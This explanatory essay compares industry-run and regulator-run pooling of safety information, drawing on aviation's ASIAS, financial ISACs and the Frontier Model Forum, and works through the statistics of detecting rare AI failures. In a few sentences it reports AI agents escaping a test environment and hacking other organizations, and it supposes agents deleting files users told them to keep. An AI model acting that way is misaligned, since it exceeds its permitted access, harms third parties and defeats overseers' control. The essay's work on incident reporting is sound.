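# Industry-run safety information sharing as an alternative to pooling by regulators

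## What it means to pool safety information, and who can do it

Pooling safety information means combining records of failures, hazards and close calls from several firms so that someone can analyze them together. Firms already gather such records in their own work. Airlines collect flight-recorder data, banks log attempted break-ins, and AI developers record tests in which a model misbehaved. Each firm keeps some of its failures quiet because publicity can bring lawsuits or lost customers. On its own, a firm cannot tell whether its rivals have had the same failures, so it may mistake an industry-wide fault for bad luck.

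This problem is plainest at small firms. Even an operator with 20 aircraft and dozens of pilots has only limited data of its own, according to Mark Wulber, director of operations at a Colorado charter airline, in *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), an article from NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation. Large firms have the same problem with rare events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon said that their systems had also hacked other organizations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that nobody had previously discovered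 or disclosed the similar incidents at other firms. A pool could have gathered the incidents that firms knew about and had kept to themselves, but not those they had yet to notice, though news of OpenAI's case seems to have given the other firms a reason to look.

Firms that publish safety information separately are not pooling it. In September 2026 OpenAI released six more reports of unexpected behavior in its models, along with a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called this a step in the right direction but noted that the process remains internal and voluntary. OpenAI decides which cases to describe and how, and other developers don't have to describe theirs in the same way.

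Either a public authority or the firms themselves can pool safety information. In regulator pooling, an authority receives information from many firms, usually because the law requires them to report it. The standard example is a drug regulator, whose staff can compare trial results that companies never show one another. In consortium pooling, firms exchange information through a body that they set up or govern (a consortium), under rules they have agreed on. Both can be used at once. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) treats developers and governments as needing much the same knowledge. A developer may revise its safety policy after learning of a new risk, and officials need to understand in detail the same risk and the methods for reducing it.

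### Three arrangements between public and private

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has the closest ties to a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched it jointly with the industry in October 2007. Seven airlines joined at the start, and more than 220 operators now participate, according to ASIAS. Its current participant list includes 45 commercial air carriers, 161 general aviation and on-demand operators, and 17 helicopter operators. Manufacturers, trade associations, employee groups and universities also take part. The FAA funds the program, according to a 2017 account by the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), and operators join free of charge.

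The industry and the FAA share control of ASIAS. A joint executive board used to authorize its analyses. That board has since grown into the US Aviation Safety Team, which has one chair from the industry and one from the FAA, according to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025). The data steward is MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the federal government and helped to establish ASIAS (MITRE, 2023). Members trust MITRE, as a third party, to hold their records, de-identify them by removing details that show which firm or person they came from, and release only agreed results. Each participant keeps ownership of what it submits, and under ASIAS rules no other participant can open it directly.

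In May 1998, a US presidential directive asked each sector of critical infrastructure to set up an organization for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. These organizations are called information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. Infrastructure owners and operators founded them, typically as non-profits, and some were running by 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The council coordinates the centers and now has 28 member organizations.

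FS-ISAC, the center for financial services, is an example of a member-run center. Regulated financial firms and their trade associations can join, and the board is elected from the membership. Members pay annual dues based on their exposure to cyber risk, which FS-ISAC judges by criteria such as assets and revenue. Its *Operating Rules* bar regulators and supervisors from its channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own agency's systems. FS-ISAC also posts liaisons to the US and British government cybersecurity agencies to bring official warnings back to members. Members' information goes to those agencies only with the explicit permission of the firm that supplied it.

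Public money can matter even to a body that its members govern. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, and for more than 20 years federal subsidies let them join for free. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* reports that after the Department of Homeland Security canceled the funding in 2025, the center began charging fees and lost more than half its members. When a city leaves, the center stops receiving that city's evidence about attacks.

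The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has the fewest members and the least public involvement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 as a body for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees its executive director, according to the FMF's *Our mission*. Amazon and Meta have since joined. A new member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has safety review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also promise financial support for at least three years, under the criteria in the FMF's *Membership*. In March 2025 all members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

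These arrangements range from more public to more private. The FAA funds ASIAS and governs it jointly with industry; ISACs are mostly member-run, with links to government; the FMF is industry-supported. Comparing them with a regulator therefore doesn't cleanly separate industry-run sharing from government-run sharing. Even if ASIAS works well, that would be weak evidence of what airlines would have achieved without federal money and the FAA's own records, which ASIAS combines with theirs. The FMF is better evidence of what firms do by themselves, but it has had a sharing agreement for well under two years.

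A program that includes a regulator can also be voluntary. Airlines choose whether to join ASIAS, and the FAA says the industry has "wide discretion" over whether to carry out the safety measures that come from the joint work. The FAA takes part as a partner, and its power to compel airlines lies outside the program.

Several proposals from 2026 fall elsewhere on the scale. More than 120 technology organizations have published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a confidential channel for AI security incidents whose findings no single vendor could control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a standards body without government oversight. At the public end, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence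 Wong, suggested in October that countries and other willing parties exchange incident reports in a small pilot.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them by timing, direction and purpose:

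| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, usually ahead of any particular event | Among all participants | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually from a firm to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

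Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment. Response means shutting the agent down, fixing the weakness it exploited and helping anyone it harmed. Reporting means notifying the authority before a deadline if the event meets a legal threshold. Sharing means telling other developers about that weakness so that they can check their own systems.

Consortium pooling relies on sharing, and regulator pooling relies mainly on reporting, though a developer may also voluntarily brief an agency about a preliminary finding, which the Forum counts as sharing. Reports to officials become pooled information only when somebody combines them and passes on what they show. OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that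 the EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry.

Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, are usually more numerous than accidents. The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about whether firms should have to report them. The Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because broad legal definitions would overwhelm officials with reports and discourage firms from passing on early warnings. It adds that if taking part in a sharing forum could trigger a duty to report, firms would rationally say less there. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.

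The Forum's members have an interest in the answer because a wider reporting duty would fall on them. The worry about volume is still fair, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. But the Hugging Face case is a reason not to leave so much to voluntary channels. It was an actual intrusion into another company's systems, well beyond a near miss, yet California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. With the threshold that high, the public depends on firms' goodwill for reports of serious incidents as well as minor anomalies.

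### Five questions about any pool

How much people can learn from pooled safety information depends on who contributes, how much of what they know they share, whether the data are comparable, who sees the results, and who can act on them. This is true of both a regulator's files and a consortium's database.

Contribution is the obvious weak point of a voluntary pool, because of free-riding: taking the benefit of what others share while contributing little or nothing. A warning about a new attack protects a bank whether or not that bank has ever sent a warning of its own. Some one-way use does no harm. FS-ISAC has a category for small US community institutions and credit unions, those with under $1 billion in assets, that choose to receive only critical alerts and take no part in the members' platforms. Such institutions probably see little that larger banks miss, and a protected credit union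 is good for the sector. Free-riding does damage when the silent firm holds evidence that nobody else has. In a pool of six AI developers, one silent member removes a sixth of the sources; among the 45 commercial carriers in ASIAS, one silent airline removes about 2%. (Firms differ greatly in size, so these fractions are only a rough guide.)

A firm can also contribute often and still mislead through selective reporting, which means sharing some findings and withholding others so that the pool gives a biased picture. Suppose ten firms each have 20 near misses, 15 caused by outside attackers and five by the firm's own weak controls. If every firm shares only the attacks, the pool holds 150 of the 200 events, but an analyst who reads them all will conclude that weak internal controls never cause trouble. An eleventh firm that reported the same way would make that wrong conclusion look better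 supported. A random sample of 40 of the 200 events would give a more accurate picture. The number of records in a pool is the easiest figure for its organizers to publish, but it is poor evidence of how much analysts can learn from it.

Even complete and honest records may not be comparable if developers count different things. One developer might log every attempt by a model to leave its test environment while another logs only the successes, so adding their totals would not give a meaningful count. The Frontier Model Forum raises this problem about mandatory reporting, where vague definitions leave each organization to interpret the criteria in its own way, but it applies equally to voluntary sharing. Wong proposed that countries begin by agreeing on common incident categories, The Straits Times reports. Airlines are further along. ASIAS's *Overview* describes benchmarks that let an operator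 compare its safety performance with the whole industry's, which would be impossible if each airline defined the events differently.

Sharing arrangements also differ in who can see the information. In August 2025, the FAA proposed to shield US Aviation Safety Team information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that firms would otherwise be reluctant to provide it. FS-ISAC withholds a contributing firm's name unless the firm agrees to release it. The FMF at first limited its exchange to its own members. These limits make it safer for firms to be candid, but they also leave fewer people able to learn from the results or check them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, looked at the FMF agreement and found the details of its implementation and use unclear.

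Once a hazard is found, someone still has to act on it. In aviation, joint safety teams draw up measures that operators adopt voluntarily, though the FAA can also use what it learns to change its own procedures and regulations. At FS-ISAC, each member decides what the information means for its purchasing, and because of antitrust law the center may not recommend for or against a boycott of any vendor. The FMF agreement lists the safety purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. It permits these uses but does not require them, so a member that hears of a dangerous flaw in its own model can still release the model on schedule unless some authority outside the Forum has the power to stop the release.

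## How pooling reveals risks that one firm cannot see

Pooling helps most with rare failures. If a fault occurs once in 100 sessions, each firm will find it within days and learn little from its rivals' counts. If it occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a firm may see it only once and dismiss it as the result of an odd user request.

### Six firms and one rare failure

In a hypothetical example, six developers run similar AI agents, and once in 100,000 sessions an agent deletes files that the user told it to keep. If each firm reviews 50,000 sessions, it should expect half a case (50,000 ÷ 100,000), and the six together should expect three.

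Luck decides how many cases actually turn up. For rare, independent events, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k cases when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 0.5, a firm has a 39% chance of seeing at least one case and a 1.4% chance of seeing three or more. For the pool of 300,000 sessions, λ = 3, and those chances rise to 95% and 58%.

Drug safety analysts search large databases of reported side effects for patterns. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists a minimum of three reports, or sometimes five, among the usual conditions for treating a drug and a reaction as a pair worth checking. But a single grave case can justify action by itself.

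The 95% figure overstates the benefit of pooling, because it is also the chance that at least one of the six firms has a case when they all work alone. Pooling helps by letting someone notice that several isolated oddities are the same fault. If there are exactly three cases, there is a 56% chance that they fell at three different firms, each with a single strange session on file. The chance that at least one of the six firms reaches three cases by itself is about 8%, compared with 58% for the pool.

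These figures assume that sessions fail independently, that the failure rate is the same everywhere, and that reviewers recognize every case. But agents that share a model and work on the same task may fail together. Cases then come in clusters, so a firm is more likely to see none, and five cases at one firm may all come from a single event.

Large developers also need the pool less than the example suggests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to check forecasts of misbehavior against what happened after release. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer would have about 13 cases in a sample that size from its own traffic. But the sample left out business traffic, conversations with attached files and sessions with the coding agent Codex, so it is poor evidence about failures that occur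 mainly in those settings. Large developers gain from pooling where their own review is limited, or where a failure is far rarer than one in 100,000.

### When nobody has seen a case

A firm in the example has a 61% chance of finding nothing, and its staff may then conclude that the failure doesn't happen. Surgeons have made the same mistake. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. They recommended a shortcut, now known as the rule of three, for an event that has not occurred in n trials. If n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n.

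The 3 comes from finding the highest rate at which a record with no events is still plausible. The chance of no events in n trials at rate p is roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3.

If one firm finds no cases in 50,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the firm's clean record is still compatible with a rate six times as high. For a pool with no cases in 300,000 sessions, the bound is about 1 in 100,000.

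The firms get this benefit only if they combine their counts. If each of the six reports only its own upper bound of 6 in 100,000, the average is still 6 in 100,000 and the extra evidence is lost. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related criticism that the rule's pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities estimated this way.

Even a large record with no cases may rule out very little. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 patient-years, without a case of liver failure. The trials exclude only rates above 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 100 times the normal rate if liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 per year. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*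 (2026) notes that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million sessions, the six firms would need three million sessions without a failure.

### Telling a new risk from ordinary mishaps

Three cases are persuasive only if the event almost never happens otherwise. Some files will disappear whichever agent people use, because users sometimes give confusing instructions. Analysts need many more cases to show that a new model has raised the rate above this background.

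Hawken, Wilson and Wilson (2024), in *Using Vaccine Safety Data to Demonstrate the Potential of Pooled Data Analysis*, calculated how much sooner Canada could detect vaccine risks if its provinces pooled their separate vaccination records. For an event like myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, with a background rate of about 1 in 100,000 and a threefold increase after vaccination, analysts would need 47 cases for a 90% chance of detecting the increase. Ontario alone, at 50,000 doses a day, would take 94 days to accumulate that many, while the whole country would take 37. For a rare clotting disorder in adults aged 18 to 39, pooling data from six provinces would reveal the problem 49 days sooner than Ontario's data alone and might avert 28 cases.

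These are calculations, not results from a working system, and they assume similar rates in every province. Hawken and colleagues also name the lack of standardized immunization data as an obstacle. But the calculations show that pooling can save weeks even when the largest member already has a big share of the population.

Smaller increases in risk take far more data to detect. *ETHER*, a proposal for a shared European registry of surgical patients, considers a severe outcome that normally occurs in 1 patient in 10,000. Detecting a fourfold increase would take roughly 100,000 patients, and detecting a doubling would take almost 600,000. Six AI developers that pooled 50,000 sessions each could probably detect the fourfold increase, but not the doubling.

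A larger pool also brings false alarms. Suppose analysts track 1,000 kinds of failure, and ordinary mishaps produce an average of half a case of each. By the Poisson formula, about 14 kinds will reach three cases by chance. Someone has to read the records to find out which patterns are real.

### Missing members and missing cases

Now suppose that two of the six firms in the invented example stay out, or that all six join but each withholds half its cases. Either change does serious damage:

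| | Sessions counted | Expected cases | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more | Average estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All six firms | 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 58% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two firms stay out | 200,000 | 2 | 86% | 32% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All six join, each withholding half its cases | 300,000 | 1.5 | 78% | 19% | 1 in 200,000 |

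When two firms stay out, the pool loses both their sessions and their cases. The estimated rate becomes less precise but is still right on average, as long as the absent firms resemble the others. They may not, because a firm with an embarrassing record has more reason to stay out. If the two absent firms had all the failures, the remaining four would report none.

Withholding cases is worse because the sessions stay in the count. If members withhold half their cases, the estimate is half the true rate, however many sessions the pool covers. If the pool has no reports in 300,000 sessions, the upper bound on the rate is then 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Analysts can correct for this only if they know how much is missing, and usually they won't.

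The share of cases withheld could plausibly be higher than half. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions. If the six developers withheld 94% of their cases, the chance of three or more reaching the pool would be less than one in a thousand. Under-reporting in medicine can be unintentional, and AI developers may overlook fewer cases than doctors do because they can search their logs automatically. But they also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find.

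An absence of reports is therefore stronger evidence of safety when more firms take part and report honestly. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% have answered. The first city's responses are much better evidence that burglary is rare, but only if residents are telling the truth.

### What a de-identified total can hide

Suppose instead that one firm's agent deletes files in 6 of every 100,000 sessions and the other five agents never do. The faulty firm expects three cases in its 50,000 sessions, and those are the only cases expected in the pool of 300,000. The pooled rate is again 1 in 100,000, the same as if all six agents occasionally deleted files at that rate. Five firms may spend money looking for a fault they don't have, while the sixth firm's customers face six times the pooled risk.

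If the pool publishes a total of three cases, the faulty firm can subtract its own three and see that no other member had any. The other five firms can't tell which of their rivals is the source, so only the faulty firm can identify it, and that firm has the most to lose by disclosing it.

A data steward can learn more by keeping a code for each firm, even if the members see only totals. If all six products had the same rate, the chance that three cases would all come from a single firm would be 1 in 36, or about 3%. A steward who saw that pattern would have good reason to contact the firm privately.

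Adding firms' totals together can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two firms try the same safeguard and it halves the failure rate at both. At the firm with riskier work, the rate falls from 20 to 10 per 100,000 sessions, and at the other from 2 to 1. The riskier firm uses the safeguard in 400,000 of its 500,000 sessions, and the safer firm in only 100,000 of its 500,000. The combined total is 41 failures in 500,000 sessions with the safeguard and 28 in 500,000 without it, so a safeguard that works appears to do harm. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Hammad and colleagues warn of the same danger when analysts combine drug trials without keeping the trials separate. Analysts can avoid it by comparing sessions within each firm before combining the results, but only if they can still tell which records came from the same firm.

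### Rates, threat indicators and findings

The calculations so far concern failure rates, which divide the number of failures by the number of sessions in which a failure could have occurred. Firms can also pool threat indicators, such as an internet address or a malicious file linked to an attack, and findings or tools, such as a description of a weakness, a fix or a test that others can run.

Only rates can show how common a failure is, whether it is getting worse and whether one product fails more often than another. They are also the hardest data to pool, because every member has to count the same thing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined test results that AI developers had published and found that their units differed. An OpenAI figure counted repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks,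 with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and about a 45% chance in 30, so those two figures should not be averaged. A reported 0% with no denominator is also hard to pool, because it might mean none in ten or, after rounding, four in a thousand.

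Firms also have to agree on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculated failure rates under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and those two plus gibberish. Multiplying each rate by the expected number of queries gives three different forecasts of incidents for the same model. Inconsistent definitions can also hide a real problem. Hammad and colleagues explain that when researchers apply the criteria for liver damage unevenly and at random, the errors usually make the link between the drug and the harm look weaker.

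When a pool has reports but no data on how much each agent is used, analysts can still compare the shares of reports that concern a given problem. Suppose that 20 of 200 reports about one agent concern deleted files (10%), against 20 of 1,000 reports about all other agents (2%). The ratio of these shares is five, and drug-safety analysts commonly treat a ratio of two or more, with at least three reports and a statistical test, as a reason to investigate. The ratio stays at five if the agent's maker withholds half of its reports of every kind, but drops to about 2.6 if the maker withholds half of its reports about deleted files and no others. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that such ratios cannot measure risk or prove a cause.

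Threat indicators are useful even without a denominator. When one firm reports a malicious address, every other firm can search its own logs for it and block it the same day. A match is evidence that the attack has spread, but finding no match proves little, because attackers can change addresses and files. A list of 10,000 indicators also does not show how likely a member is to be attacked. Members still need a common format that gives the date and the reason for suspicion, or they may block harmless traffic.

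A finding can be useful after a single case, because other firms can try to reproduce it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures that a developer knows about, and can fix or plan for, from those that testing has not yet revealed. A developer can only estimate the chance of meeting an unrevealed failure, or put an upper limit on it. The classic estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 50,000 sessions turned up ten kinds once each, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1 in 5,000. A rival's finding can reveal one of these unknown failures to the developer before any user meets it.

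A developer cannot learn from a rival's report how often the failure will occur in its own product. The basic method of Li and colleagues requires tests on the same mix of tasks that the system will face after release, and a rival's customers may use their agents differently. Shared tools can narrow this gap. If all six firms run the same test for deleted files, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring, their results are comparable from the start, though they measure performance on the test and not the failure rate among real users.

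## How ASIAS collects and uses airline data

Flight recorders measure speed, height and much else on every flight, including the great majority on which nothing goes wrong. Airlines therefore have the count of uneventful flights required to calculate a failure rate. ASIAS combines these measurements with written accounts from the people involved, so its analysts can study how often something happens and why.

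### Two records of one landing

Suppose an airliner descends toward a runway too fast and too high, which pilots call an unstable approach. The crew slows down late and lands safely. Officials have no accident to investigate, but the airline may hold two records of the approach.

ASIAS uses data from Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), a voluntary program in which an airline routinely collects and analyzes digital data from its aircraft. It also uses data from the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), through which employees can report safety problems, including their own violations, to the airline and the FAA without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisal. These definitions come from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit that Congress ordered after a Colgan Air flight crashed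 in 2009.

The recorder can show that the aircraft was 20 knots too fast, but not that a controller had asked the crew to keep its speed up, which a pilot can include in a report. Because pilots choose what to report, the number of ASAP reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. MITRE therefore treats the reports as "indicators of potential risk" and uses them alongside data that pilots don't have to volunteer.

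The airline removes details that identify the crew and the company before it sends the records to MITRE. A memorandum of understanding between the two sets out how MITRE may store, use and pass on the data. At first, airlines agreed to take part only if their flight data stayed on servers in their own data centers, which made the analysis inefficient, according to a report to Congress by the FAA (2020). They accepted central storage once they had come to trust the program.

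In 2015 the participants also agreed to let analysts combine different records of the same flight, which the FAA calls fusion. For the unstable approach, analysts could combine the recorder data and the pilot's report with the radar track, the weather and any report from the controller. They might then find that rushed approaches are common on one arrival route in a tailwind. Combining records makes a flight easier to recognize, so the program encrypts flight-specific details and removes identifiers such as the aircraft's tail number. In 2020 analysts still did much of the merging by hand, and the FAA called the process laborious.

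### From a pattern to a safety measure

A pattern of unstable approaches by crews from many airlines at one runway matters far more to the rest of the industry than a single unstable approach. For most of the program's life, the joint executive board, with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labor organizations, decided whether to investigate such patterns. Under the present procedure, as ASIAS describes it, a working group first evaluates the possible hazard. A separate safety assurance team then decides whether to enter it in a national registry of safety issues and study it further.

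Airlines can learn from ASIAS without waiting for a study by comparing themselves with its industry benchmarks, which it introduced in 2010 and shares through an online portal. For example, it has built measures of unstable approaches for business aviation. If an operator found that 3% of its approaches were unstable when the norm was 1%, it could retrain its pilots without any other operator learning of the problem. ASIAS has to track which operator supplied which data to make this comparison.

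Hazards that affect many airlines go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between government and industry formed in 1997. CAST designs measures, called safety enhancements, that airlines and the FAA carry out. ASIAS then tracks whether the hazards become less common.

The first case to complete the whole process began when crews in Northern California reported a growing number of incorrect or unnecessary warnings that they were about to hit the ground. Analysts studied the alerts and used what they learned to find other places in the country with the same problem. A single airline could not easily have discovered how widespread it was. ASIAS finished the study in 2008, and CAST adopted the first of three resulting enhancements in 2009.

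In 2014 CAST adopted measures to address aircraft straying from their assigned satellite-guided departure routes. The measures came entirely from ASIAS data, and no accident or incident prompted them. A 2021 study examined abnormalities in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway. ASIAS says the study was possible only with fused data. After the study, the FAA issued a safety alert to operators.

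A 2020 study of unstable approaches in general aviation, which covers private and business flying, led only to a briefing that reminded crews to watch their aircraft's energy. The result was much stronger at Denver, where arriving aircraft on neighboring runways had set off collision warnings. In 2022 the airport got a new approach path, angled three degrees away from the parallel runway. The change took what ASIAS calls a decade-long effort, and it required a joint FAA and industry team that could redesign the approach, not just better data.

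### Why airlines and pilots contribute

Airlines and pilots give ASIAS evidence of their own mistakes, so they want to know how others can use it. Under the program's rules, participants may use the information only to find, monitor and reduce system-wide hazards, never to punish anyone.

Congress has added legal protection through 49 U.S.C. 40123, which lets the FAA withhold safety information that people provide voluntarily, even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency's rules for doing this are in 14 CFR Part 193. The FAA must first issue an order explaining why a particular type of information qualifies, as it proposed to do for US Aviation Safety Team material in 2025.

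The protection has large exceptions. Under the proposed order, the FAA would not protect reports that involve possible crimes, substance abuse, deliberate falsification, or reckless or intentional misconduct, or those that "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". An official who read that last phrase broadly could apply it to many unstable approaches. The rules also let the FAA publish de-identified summaries to justify new regulations. A court can order it to release more, so an airline that expects a lawsuit can't be sure that its information will stay secret.

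MITRE gives airlines further protection by holding their records outside the FAA. The FAA describes MITRE as a neutral site, and airlines would not share sensitive data until the parties had agreed on protection and de-identification. However, MITRE isn't financially independent of the FAA, because it runs the agency's research center under a contract whose renewal MITRE announced in 2022. Airlines have to rely on the terms of their agreements and on MITRE's record of keeping to them.

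An airline that wanted to use the pooled data to discipline its crews would also have to persuade the pilots' union first. Labor organizations had seats on the executive board that approved each study, and unions are among the members of the US Aviation Safety Team.

More than 500 airline safety professionals attend InfoShare, a closed-door meeting held twice a year, where they describe problems they have seen. ASIAS analysts then search the data for signs of the same problems elsewhere. If a safety manager describes a run of unstable approaches at one airport, for example, the analysts can check whether other carriers have had them too.

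The FAA has also pushed airlines to take part. In June 2009, after the Colgan crash, it publicly urged them to set up programs such as ASAP and FOQA, though it could not require either program or make airlines share the data they collected. But an airline has more reason to agree to a request from its regulator than to one from a rival, and a consortium without a regulator would lack that advantage.

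### Growth and coverage

ASIAS grew quickly in its first years. It reports seven original members, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (OIG) counts 11. A follow-up audit by the OIG (2021) gives the most recent estimate of coverage.

| Date | Airlines | Reported extent of the data |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 7 or 11 | Fewer than 1 million flight records |
| January 2013 | 44 | More than 9 million flights and 136,000 ASAP reports; 95% of operations |
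| March 2020 | 45 | More than 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports |
| September 2020 | 41 | 99% of operations, according to the FAA |
| Current participant list | 45 | More than 220 operators of all kinds |

The drop from 45 airlines to 41 within 2020 may not mean that any left. The FAA counted carriers with active data-sharing agreements, while the auditors counted airlines whose data were in the system.

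In 2013, the 44 members of ASIAS accounted for 95% of flights under Part 121, the FAA's rules for airlines that mostly fly larger aircraft on schedules, but not all of them shared every kind of record. Thirty-nine submitted pilots' ASAP reports and only 24 submitted FOQA data, so ASIAS had the flight-recorder data needed to count unstable approaches for only about 41% of operations. It also had far fewer reports from mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew than from pilots.

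MITRE considered that sample large enough to represent the industry. It was more concerned about airlines and aircraft types that were missing altogether. ASIAS had no recorder data for some fleets that each made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year, including small turboprops such as the Saab 340 and the Beech 1900. Many older aircraft lacked the necessary equipment, and some carriers could not afford to install it. More data from large jets would not have revealed a fault found only in those turboprops.

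Some of the data that members collected never reached the pool. One airline captured only about 60 to 75% of its flight data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download it all. Airlines also categorized their ASAP reports differently, so MITRE had to reclassify them with automatic tools. When a problem came from an airline's own equipment or procedures, the FAA and MITRE could only ask the airline to fix it.

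### What auditors found in 2013 and 2021

The FAA wanted ASIAS to become a predictive tool that could identify risks before they caused accidents or incidents. In 2013 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found significant progress but judged that prediction was still several years away. The FAA planned to have software that could detect unusual trends in flight data by 2014 and, by 2016, find abnormal flights that existing models missed. By 2018 analysts were to estimate the likelihood of each dangerous aircraft state, such as two aircraft flying too close together. At the time of a later audit, the FAA did not expect to have predictive capabilities fully in place until 2025. The auditors also found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

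Despite the delay, ASIAS had found at least one hazard before it caused an accident, and the 2014 measures on departure routes addressed it. But analysts who notice that aircraft keep leaving their routes still need to do more work before they can estimate how likely a collision is.

The auditors' more serious criticism was that FAA safety inspectors could not see national trends drawn from confidential airline data. Inspectors often had access to voluntary reports at the airline they oversaw but could not see data from other airlines, so an inspector might see several unstable approaches at one carrier without knowing whether the whole industry had the same problem. In 2013 the FAA had only about 70 accounts for confidential ASIAS data, mainly for people who ran the program or sat on its teams. Inspectors could attend InfoShare, but the FAA neither required them to go nor distributed the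 slides.

The auditors surveyed 893 inspectors and analysts, and 475 replied. Of the 292 who had some knowledge of ASIAS, 216 (74%) thought that access to national trends would improve their oversight. That is about 45% of everyone who replied, but many of the others had never heard of the program. Inspectors wanted to put the trends into the tool that helped them decide which parts of an airline's operation to check most closely. The survey measured opinion, so it can't show how many hazards they would have caught.

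The FAA replied that airlines had never meant their voluntary data to be used for surveillance, and that it already shared the lessons indirectly through CAST. Airlines might well share less if they expected inspectors to search their reports for violations. But the auditors had recommended giving inspectors only combined, de-identified trends, which would pose much less risk to any one airline. Some risk would remain, because a trend for an aircraft that only two airlines fly could reveal which one had the problem. The FAA agreed that the trends would help inspectors.

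It also agreed to all four recommendations in the audit:

- name the office responsible for distributing the trends;
- give inspectors and headquarters staff protected access to them on a regular schedule;
- issue guidance on how to use them;
- let inspectors comment on whether the information about CAST measures was useful.

The FAA considered the first of these already done, but the auditors asked for more evidence. The FAA set a deadline of September 30, 2014 for the trends. It had missed such deadlines before. In 2009 it promised to get ASAP trends to inspectors by December 2010, and it later moved the date to December 2015.

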